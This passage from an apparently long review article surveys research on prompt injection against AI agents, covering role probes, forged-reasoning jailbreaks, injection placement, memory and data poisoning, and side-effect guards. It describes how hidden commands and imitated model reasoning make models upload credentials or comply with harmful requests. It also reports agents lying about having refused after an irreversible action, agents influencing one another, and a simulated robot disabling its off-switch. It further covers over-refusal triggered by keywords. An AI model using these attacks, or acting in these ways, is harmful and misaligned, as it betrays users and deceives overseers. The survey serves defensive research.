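For a token with representation h, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call P(user | h) the token's "Userness" and P(tool | h) its "Toolness". They measured both on messages from real users, first under the correct user label and then under a tool label, as if the words had come from a web page.

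| Model | Userness under user label | Userness under tool label | Toolness under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points under the tool label. It would have fallen to almost zero if the label determined the role, so on this measure the style of the text mattered much more than its label.

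Attackers can also claim a role. The researchers hid a command to upload a file of login credentials in web pages and surrounded it with 212 different pieces of text. Some stated that the command came from the user, while others imitated the role markers of other models. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role the surrounding text claimed.

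Imitating a model's reasoning worked on a wider range of models. Ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models tested. When the researchers added a paragraph to the web page that argued for obeying the command in the style of the model's private reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models recognise roles by style and resist familiar attacks by memorising them. Their evidence that style matters is strong, but their evidence that labels hardly matter is weaker, because a model could store the label in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The comparison in the table also measures only the probe's scores, so it doesn't show whether changing the label would change the model's behaviour.

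### What newer training rules out

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from early defences. Meta-SecAlign, which varies the position of the injection, failed the first step in only 5.2% of AgentDojo tasks and completed 85.6% of them. So training a model to distrust outside text doesn't have to stop it from using tools.

Some evidence also suggests that Meta-SecAlign uses the label. When Li and Zhao moved the 500 attack prompts from the user role to the role for untrusted data and added a short request to process them, the model's refusal rate rose from 68.0% to 79.6%. In a separate test, they put trigger phrases in tool outputs under the untrusted role, and the model completed 89.7% of the tasks without refusing or mentioning a threat. This kind of training is supposed to make a model ignore planted phrases and finish the user's task, though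 Li and Zhao count the lack of warnings as a failure.

IH-Challenge includes permitted password requests, so training on it penalizes a model for refusing on the basis of a keyword. On a separate benchmark of permitted password requests, the trained model scored 90%, compared with 91% before training, while its resistance to attacks improved. This suggests that the model responds to what the trusted message permits. Guo and colleagues also found better resistance to attacks that put a fake system message inside a lower-ranked message, so their training offers some protection against text that merely claims authority.

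For SecPO, Chen and colleagues trained on strong, varied attacks, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising a few phrases. SecPO's results on injections that resemble the user's task suggest that the trained model does more than reject off-topic text.

None of this evidence shows whether models respond to the label itself or to other features that accompany it. Because Guo and colleagues put every conflicting instruction in the lower-ranked role, a model could do well by favouring the earliest instruction or by resisting text that argues with it. To rule this out, a test would have to put the same words under a trusted and an untrusted label and check that the model obeys only the trusted version. It should also vary how much text comes before the real instruction.

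The model that Guo and colleagues trained with IH-Challenge needs a separate test against forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that this attack worked on GPT-5-Mini, the model that Guo and colleagues started from, but they did not try it on the trained version.

Another option is to make the label easier for the model to detect. A language model receives a number for each token's position, and Wang and colleagues left a gap of several hundred in the numbering between the trusted and untrusted text. With their original training data, this raised Llama 3's resistance to one set of password-extraction attacks from 33% to 62%. Resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, so making the label easier to detect was not enough by itself.

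### Words that merely sound dangerous

Training on harm can go wrong in the same way. If most training requests that mention explosives are unsafe, a model can learn to react to the vocabulary without judging the harm. This may be why o3 refused the blunter of the two pyrotechnics questions.

*The Autonomy Tax* reports that Llama 3 with SecAlign refused one of 30 harmless technical passages that used words such as "override" in everyday contexts, but 14 of 31 that used them in discussions of security. For instance, it helped with overriding a timeout setting but not with bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. These figures are only suggestive, because SecAlign is a source-based defence and the researchers had selected passages that defended models tended to refuse.

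There is better evidence that the right wording can make a harmful request succeed. Ye and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, which complied with at most 4% of them, even with standard jailbreaks. They then added a paragraph to each request, written like the model's own reasoning and ending with the conclusion that the rules allowed the model to help. Compliance rose above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models.

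The argument in the forged paragraph had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. Absurd reasons, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose, with the same arguments, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. The requests were equally harmful in every version. So a model trained to refuse harmful requests still has to identify the source of some of its input, because it has to distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation.

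Judging actions instead of requests should help, since a bank transfer has the same effect however the request is worded. But a model could still learn the shortcut of associating harm with particular tools. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained to spot dangerous uploads would have to treat every upload as suspicious, including those its user wants. An agent trained on examples of theft might do the same with every payment to a new account.

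Developers can test for this with pairs of actions that use the same tool and similar wording but have different effects. For example, they could ask an agent to delete user 7731, once with records showing a disposable test account and once with records showing a real customer. An agent that refused both requests would look safe if the test included only the real customer.

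## What happens when influence arrives by a route the training did not cover?

A model that has learned a shortcut can pass any test that resembles its training, so a more informative test changes something about the attack. Suppose a developer has trained an agent to ignore payment orders in emails. An attacker could try to get around this training in at least four ways:

- New wording: the order still arrives by email, but in a style that the training emails did not use.
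- A new place: the order is in a calendar entry, which the software correctly labels as untrusted.
- A lost label: the agent saves the order to its memory, and the software later presents the memory as trusted text or gives it no label.
- No instruction: the email contains false information, such as the bank details in case B, and the agent uses it while doing what its user asked.

In principle, a harm rule should work equally well when an instruction is worded differently, appears in a new place or loses its source label, because the payment does the same damage each time. A source rule should also handle new wording and new places as long as the model relies on the label, but without the label it has no basis for a decision. False information is hard for both rules. In practice, models learn either rule only partly, so even the easier cases need testing.

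### New wording in a familiar place

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated software systems, such as one for hospital billing, and hid orders in text that an agent would read while doing 87 ordinary tasks. They wrote the orders in six styles, and success rates varied widely between them. Against GPT-5, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time with the oldest style, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and 59.1% of the time with a newer one that suggests which tool to call. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates ranged from 3.5% to 63.2%.

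They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a separate set of simulated systems. The model first learned from successful runs without attacks, then practised on tasks with hidden orders for this reward:

reward = (score on the user's task) − (score on the attacker's task)

The agent loses points for doing the attacker's task whether or not it is harmful, so the training is closer to the source rule than to the harm rule.

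Mou and colleagues trained one version of the model on three styles of attack and tested it on the other three to see how it handled new wording. The table compares this version with three others on the same test.

| Training | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary tasks, no attacks | 28.8% | 72.0% |
| Attacks in three other styles | 26.9% | 73.3% |
| Attacks in all six styles | 25.5% | 74.6% |

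The model did almost as well on unfamiliar attack styles as the version trained on them, and Mou and colleagues conclude that the defence carries over to new attacks. But training on attacks added little defence, only 1.8 of the 10.3 points of improvement, while training on ordinary tasks added 8.4. More than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

The attack training helped more on AgentDojo, which another team built. The full training reduced the attack success rate there to 18.3%, compared with 27.1% after training on ordinary tasks alone. SecPO also resisted search methods that were not in its training much better. The small gain in the held-out test may therefore be due more to weak training attacks than to a limit on what source training can do.

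Models trained to judge instructions by harm also have trouble with new wording, as the GPT-5.4 browser agent did when attackers reworded their malicious requests. Neither a rule about source nor a rule about harm depends on wording, so a model that fails because of rewording has not fully learned its rule. Stronger and more varied training examples could help models learn either rule.

### The same text in 36 places

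In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker's text fixed and changed only where the agent found it. (They are not the team behind IH-Challenge.) They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 24 possible goals for the attacker. The text could appear in 36 places, including source files, calendar entries, restaurant reviews and Slack messages. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the attacker's text.

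An instruction hierarchy should give all 36 places the same low rank, because the agent reads all of them through its tools. But GPT-5.4 obeyed the text 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in the project's code or data files. For comparison, the researchers also put the text in the user's prompt and in a tool description. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 carried out four of the seven goals in the coding tasks.

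| Where the text was | List every file | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 seems to have followed a mixture of a harm rule and a source rule, in which outside text can get it to do things that seem routine but not things that are plainly destructive. Harm alone can't explain its behavior, because deleting the account file does the same damage wherever the instruction comes from, yet the model deleted it about two-thirds of the time when the instruction was in the user's prompt and never when it was in a file. Source alone can't explain it either, because text in the same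 README succeeded 86% of the time for one goal and never for another.

The gap between documentation and other files comes almost entirely from two goals, listing files and adding insecure code. Some of the gap also has a fairly innocent explanation. Programmers use README files to tell each other how to work on a project, and in these tasks the user told the agent to skim any documentation it came across. The user had arguably given the README a little authority, as the payer in case D might give a supplier who asks for an order number. That authority would not extend to writing an inventory of every file for someone else to collect.

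An attack's position within a document also mattered in the general tool-use tasks, where attacks on the older GPT-4o succeeded 51.2% of the time at the end of a document and 39.5% at the start. In the coding tasks, where the researchers tested GPT-5.4, the difference was less than half a percentage point. The order in which the agent read the documents made little difference in a separate test of 1,440 runs.

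The least safe places also varied by model. GPT-4o was most likely to follow instructions in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more likely to follow those in shared documents and calendar entries. So a developer can't assume that a list of dangerous places for one model holds for the next. The overall rates at which models followed these instructions differed even more.

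| Agent | Coding | Office work | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

GPT-5-mini never obeyed the text in general tool use but obeyed it about a fifth of the time in the other two settings. Saban found a similar gap between browser agents and coding agents. The general tool-use tasks are built from AgentDojo, which has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on similar material. That could explain the gap, but the developers' training data is not public, so outsiders can't confirm which settings were new to the model.

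The low rates for GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models show that a model can resist the same text in many places, but not how these models would handle more effective text. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against GPT-4o and then used it on GPT-5.4 without further training. It succeeded in a third of 30 new cases, while three standard attacks in the same places never succeeded. They did not report this test for the newer models.

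Most failed attacks ended with the agent ignoring the planted text. In the general tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% of failed attacks and explicitly refused in 0.7%; in the rest, it tried to obey and failed. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that safety mechanisms were seldom responsible. That doesn't follow, because training such as the 2024 instruction hierarchy teaches a model to carry on as if it had never seen the planted order. A model that has learned this well will look as though it didn't notice the order, and it will leave the user unaware that someone has tampered with the file.

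### Command-line agents and filters built for chat

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that act only through terminal commands. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks hidden in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Of the 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 had no added defence. In those runs, the average attack success rate was 19.6%, and no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

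Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, though the lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that ended early because they hit a spending limit. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the language model that scored the runs missed 40% of the successful attacks that people found in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted order as a necessary step in the user's task, and it completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. In the attacks that still worked against SecPO, the planted order also seemed to be a necessary part of the task.

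Nguyen and colleagues also tried to protect five of the models with Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers that developers commonly use to screen chats. Each classifier checked outside text before the agent read it and replaced anything it flagged as malicious. The average attack success rate fell only from 58.2% to about 44% on a set of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable.

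Chat safety training gives models little practice with harms of this kind. One of the attacks lowers a version number, and another makes a build script continue after an error. Neither change would look dangerous in a conversation, and a programmer might have good reason to make either one. A filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether this programmer wanted the change.

Simple reminders about sources worked better. Labelling each piece of outside text with its source reduced the average attack success rate to 25.7%. Repeatedly telling the agent to follow only the user's task reduced the rate to 14.3%, although usefulness rose by 42 points for one model and fell by 17 for another. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not test every defence on the same tasks.

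Source training also helped against attacks in the terminal. Meta-SecAlign's training used only simple, fixed attacks, but it cut the terminal attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a large one. These are among the more encouraging results for source training because the attacks came through file names, settings and program output.

Two gates outside the model did not help. Nguyen and colleagues adapted them from the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent, which limits each task to the permissions it needs. In nine of ten comparisons the gates made no clear difference, and in the tenth the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Because the gates were adaptations, the results are weak evidence about the original systems. They do illustrate how hard it is to control an agent whose only tool can do almost anything.

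The software running the agent also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model more structured tools, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some might have failed on a second attempt in the original software too, but the attack success rate against a model in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### How untrusted text gains trust

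So far, the software has known that the text came from outside. It can lose track of this when an agent saves something for later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which outside text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
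- The conversation gets too long, and the software condenses it into a summary that includes the text.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps, including one the attacker added, as a reusable skill.

In each case the agent or its software rewrites or copies the words, usually without recording who wrote them. When the memory reappears in a later session, the agent treats it as existing knowledge.

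The tests covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Attackers got their content into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and into HERMES's memory 67% of the time. Content that got in influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an attack an overall chance of success of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against HERMES.

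Since both systems used the same model, the difference comes from the software. HERMES saves information more readily, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore end up in the role with the highest authority. OpenClaw has to search its memory before it can use an entry.

In many of these tests, when the text first arrived, the prompt correctly labeled it as untrusted external data for the agent. That label was gone when the text came back.

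Skills have the same problem. Attackers planted a step in a HERMES skill in 58% of attempts, and 62% of those skills affected a later session. HERMES also refines its skills as it uses them, so if a planted step causes no error, the system may treat it as a proven part of the procedure and build later steps around it.

Suppose the agent in case B saves the false bank details to memory, and the next month they appear in its system prompt. The AgentCap gate accepts a recipient if the account number also appears in trusted data, so it would now allow the payment if the developer had classed memory as trusted.

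Text can also gain authority within a single task. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six coding agents. The attacks mostly failed when they arrived as tool output, but they succeeded in all six agents once the surrounding software presented the text as coming from the user or the system. In some cases, a separate model that reviewed the agent's actions identified the danger but approved the action anyway, because the record seemed to show that the user had asked for it.

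Better source training would not fix this and could make it worse, because a model that follows the hierarchy more faithfully will also follow a wrong label more faithfully. GPT-5.4 copied the system's account file every time the order was in the user's prompt or a tool description, but at most 17% of the time when the order was in a file. That gives some idea of how much an attacker gains when an order is treated as coming from a more trusted source.

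A harm rule has an advantage here because the action looks the same however the instruction is labeled. But the rule has to be strong enough to override an apparent request from the user, and for those reviewers it was not. It is also unlikely to stop the agent from saving the text in the first place, because writing a sentence to a file does no visible damage. The check has to come later, when the agent acts on what it saved.

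Agents can also influence one another. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that some OpenAI agents had done so over a message board that July. A developer who believes that agents can't communicate has no reason to train them on messages from other agents, or to decide how far they should trust those messages. A rule based on harm would apply regardless of which agent suggested the action.

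### More levels of trust

A memory may deserve more trust than a random web page and less than the user, but the usual roles don't allow for such distinctions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instruction a number to show its priority. The software would assign the numbers while the agent runs, following the developer's rules. Two instructions in the same message could have different priorities, and a developer could add a new source without retraining the model to recognise a new role.

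Current models do poorly at this. On 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, the best models got fewer than half right, and GPT-5.4 got about 40%. The scoring is strict because breaking a single instruction fails the whole task. A typical coding task has six instructions that the model must follow. If the model followed each one independently and at the same rate, a 40% success rate would require following each about 86% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.4), which is better than 40% but still poor for a security rule.

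Changing only how the priorities were written in the prompt lowered some leading models' accuracy by more than eight points. The tasks contained no disguised attacks, so they don't show whether an attacker could get around the priority numbers by forging a tag or arguing with the model.

The proposal assumes the software already has the right priority for each instruction. It would help an agent that records where each memory came from, because the software could give a saved email low priority when the agent retrieved it, but it can't help once that record is gone. Dash and colleagues recommend keeping the record with every memory and setting stricter rules about what an agent may save.

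### False data that looks trustworthy

An attacker may not need to give an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, note that a single tool result mixes more and less reliable data. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender can write anything in the body. Their attack puts text in the body that the model mistakes for a separate email from someone the user knows.

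They describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection with a simple comparison. Let I be the agent's instructions, T its trusted data, U its untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker can only add A to U. The attack succeeds when the model responds as if A were somewhere else:

instruction injection: response to (I, T, U + A) ≈ response to (I + A, T, U)

data injection: response to (I, T, U + A) ≈ response to (I, T + A, U)

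The trick would usually fail against conventional software, which separates fields by exact punctuation. A language model infers the structure from how the text generally looks, so an imperfect imitation can work. In tests of six models, the attack succeeded 31% to 43% of the time with JSON data and 33% to 100% of the time with web page elements.

Choi and colleagues then compared both kinds of attack on GPT-5.2 agents in AgentDojo. Instruction attacks succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while data attacks succeeded in 49.1% of 108. The model's resistance to injected instructions gave it almost no protection against injected data. The table shows how other defences performed against the data attacks.

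| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on genuine field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without data policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal data policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0.0% |

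The filter caught about a third of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which contained no instructions to detect. The model that reviewed the agent's actions allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks. It checked whether the actions fit the user's request, and these did, even though the agent was acting on wrong information.

A harm rule has the same difficulty unless the damage is obvious from the action alone. Choi and colleagues got coding agents to run harmful commands by making a stranger's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. An agent that examined the commands themselves might have refused them. In another of their attacks, the agent approved a change to a project because it falsely believed it had already reviewed the code. Approving a change is ordinary work, so the action alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

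Asking the user for approval did not solve this problem either, because the agents explained their requests using the same false information, so the change looked safe to the user.

Strict tracking stopped every data attack because it followed each value back to its source, but it reduced usefulness from 86.5% to 36.5%. CaMeL's normal version let attacks through partly because a bug dropped a value's tags when the quarantined model extracted it. The random tags, which mark genuine fields with a code the attacker can't guess, left usefulness higher, at 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as a bank statement, which the agent then processed as a whole.

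These tags would not help in case B. The account number on the invoice is false, but it is in the right field, and the agent correctly understands that the invoice came by email. An accurate record of who supplied each value can prevent data injection. To catch an ordinary false fact, the agent also has to know whether the source is reliable on that point, or check the fact elsewhere.

False facts can also reach an agent through its memory. In tests by Dash and colleagues, false statements with no instruction entered OpenClaw's memory 8.3% of the time and HERMES's 64.5% of the time. The best of four detectors caught 84% of attacks with an explicit command or other telltale pattern, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the detectors did little to narrow this gap, except for one detector, which still caught fewer than half of the attacks of either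 kind.

### A comparison nobody has run

None of these studies trains one copy of a model to judge instructions by their source and another to judge them by the harm they would cause, then compares the two on routes that neither copy's training covered. *ToolHazard* tests its model on new styles of attack and in new simulated systems, but it has no second copy trained on harms. *Where You Inject Matters* varies where the instructions are injected, but it tests finished models, whose developers probably trained them on both sources and harms.

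*INFUSE* comes closest to comparing the two approaches. Meta-SecAlign cut successful attacks by 55% and 74% relative to the same models without it, while the chat classifiers cut them by about a quarter. These results favour training on sources, but the classifiers were filters placed in front of a model, and the two defences were tested on different tasks and with different models. A model trained to judge the effects of its own commands might have done much better than a filter built for chat.

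A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same attacks, rewarding the first for ignoring orders from outside, the second for avoiding harmful results, and the third for both. The researchers would leave some places, such as calendar entries and saved memories, out of the training, then test all three copies there with correct, missing and wrong labels. They would also need to include harmless orders from outside and false data without orders, since the two rules should differ most on these. *Where You Inject Matters* already provides much of the equipment, because its 36 places come with programs that check whether the attacker's goal was met.

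## Can the harm be seen before the action is taken?

A harm rule can work against new routes only if the agent, or a gate around it, can recognise the harm before the action runs. CASEL, which matches the amount of checking to the risk, could pay the thief in case B because it underestimated the risk.

A prediction of what an action would change, and how bad that would be, is an impact estimate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, give an example that shows what it has to contain. (They are not the team behind SecPO.) An agent has to get a Python project running, so it changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. A useful estimate would have four parts:

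- Next state: the computer runs a different version of Python.
- Severity: package managers and system services that need the old version stop working.
- Reversibility: the user may have to reinstall the operating system.
- Later steps: nothing goes wrong until one of those services next runs.

With only the first part, the change looks like a routine upgrade.

The harm also has to be estimated again before each risky tool call, because a single check at the start of a task would miss reasons to stop that appear later. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, includes tasks where such reasons appear only after several tool calls. It found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

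### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers were trying to measure side effects before language-model agents were common. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a factory robot for fetching parts may forget to penalise it for breaking equipment on the way, and nobody can list every possible accident. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a method that doesn't need a complete list, called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some other goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Breaking a machine affects every goal that needs the machine, probably including the goal the designer forgot to specify.

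Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still earn for goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the reward for the task itself, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default.

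Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for freeing space on a disk, and has three other goals: editing documents, running programs and paying bills. The table gives invented values for how well it could pursue each goal after each action. The last two rows are for a separate task, paying an invoice, which also earns a reward of 1.

| Action | Documents | Programs | Other bills | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
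|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Wipe the disk | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.55 |
| Pay the supplier | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Pay the thief | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.93 |

Wiping the disk frees the most space, but its penalty is 20 out of a possible 30, which lowers its score by 0.67 × 20/30 = 0.45. The agent deletes the temporary files instead, although nobody told it that wiping disks is bad.

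If an agent compares the world with how it would have been had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have without the robot. They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise a robot could disable its own off-switch without a penalty.

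The off-switch example shows why later steps are hard to include. Suppose a robot shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only other goal gives it a point for each step it stays on. If each later point is worth 0.4% less than the one before, staying on forever is worth 250 points. A robot that disables the switch now can earn all 250, while one that does nothing now can still disable it at the next step and earn 249. The penalty for disabling it now is only 1, even though the real choice is between running forever and shutting down. The solution was to simulate several further steps of doing nothing after each action, by which time the robot that disabled the switch is still running and the one that did nothing is off.

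An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of five small grid worlds, for instance by pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. An agent with the full method caused none, but it had a perfect model of each world and could look nine steps ahead. A version without such a model still disabled the off-switch. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where the agent needed only a single random goal to avoid many side effects.

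Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that the original version requires knowing the best achievable result for every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

### A wanted payment and a stolen one

Even a perfect calculation would not solve case B. In the table, paying the supplier and paying the thief have the same penalty, because either payment leaves the agent with $2,400 less for other bills. The penalty measures how much the action changes what the agent can do next. It does not measure whether the user wanted the change.

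A larger λ would not help, because it would make both payments less attractive by the same amount. In the grid worlds, agents with a λ above 1 never finished their tasks.

The designer could add a goal that the theft would damage, such as keeping the supplier willing to deliver. Paying the thief would then have a larger penalty, because the supplier would still be unpaid. But the agent could calculate that penalty only if it already knew that the account wasn't the supplier's.

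Reversibility has the same limitation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this older research to guards for language-model agents, including POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. Most bank transfers are hard to reverse, including honest ones, so reversibility alone can't show which transfers are harmful.

### SafePred and two variants

A language model can make a rough impact estimate without calculating anything like Q, because it has read a great deal about what happens when people delete files or change settings. SafePred uses one as a world model, meaning a model that predicts what an action will do. For each action that an agent proposes on a computer, SafePred goes through these steps:

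1. The world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a set of written safety policies.
2. It predicts what will change on the screen, and separately whether the action will help the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
3. It lists any policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
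4. If the score is low enough, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and tries again.

The second step doesn't simulate each future screen in turn, because small errors would build up. The fourth step gives the agent a safe way to finish the task. In one case, an agent was about to type a made-up password into a command. After the warning, it stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

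Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent built on GPT-4o, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with the safety policies from 87% to 99% and the share that completed the task from 22% to 35%. On WASP, a set of prompt injections against web agents, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without predicting their later effects, reached 93% compliance on both sets but completed fewer tasks. On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens as the undefended agent and took about three times as long.

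These gains are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed harm, and the undefended agent already complied in 41 of them. SafePred complied in all 44, so its advantage on delayed harm comes from three tasks. Most of the improvement came from tasks with immediate risks, many of them prompt injections, where SafePred applies something close to a source rule. Its world model's prompt defines a violation as an agent carrying out adversarial instructions found on the screen, so the model has to judge where an instruction came from as well as what the action would do. Chen and colleagues also took the safety policies from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the world model had a good description of the harms being tested.

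*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does a similar job for agents that operate phones. It uses a small model trained to reject plainly malicious requests, and then to describe the screen each tap would lead to and label the action safe or unsafe. The rates below are derived from the paper's weighted scores. With a GPT-5.1 agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from about 37% to 13%, but it also cut the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92% to 65%.

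One of the training examples suggests a reason for the second drop. The user asks the agent to open Amazon and buy a white T-shirt, the agent clicks the checkout button, and the example labels this "unsafe" as an unauthorised payment. The prediction that the payment page will open is correct, but the label is wrong, or at least very cautious, because the user asked for the purchase. A model that learns from many such labels will associate harm with payments in general. The model may also be unable to check whether the user asked for a payment, because Yu and colleagues' formula for the action check includes only the screen and the proposed action as inputs.

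*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up checks by using a small network that keeps a fixed-size running summary, instead of asking a language model to reread the whole run at each step. From the summary, the network calculates one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find a confidential internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they make the file public. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with seven seconds or more for SafePred on the same tests.

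On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs it had not seen before and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. So a predictor can lose much of its accuracy when the tasks change, and training based on where an instruction came from has the same weakness.

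SafePred did far worse in these tests than in its own, flagging only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues measured whether a guard raised an alarm, while Chen and colleagues measured how the agent behaved after receiving advice. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than a rival's. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt that SafePred would score 97.6% on unfamiliar tasks.

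### Three levels of prediction

Tests of whole systems like these don't show whether the prediction itself made the agent safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined separately the steps between a prediction and a safe action. They ran each agent with no predictor, with a predictor it could consult but was free to ignore, and with a binding check that blocked risky actions and made the agent revise them. The predictor was the same model as the agent and worked the same way as SafePred's.

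The experiments used four models and two environments. One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use. Its safety score, out of 100, falls when the agent oversteps those limits. The other, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. The table shows the HarnessAudit results.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: binding |
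|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
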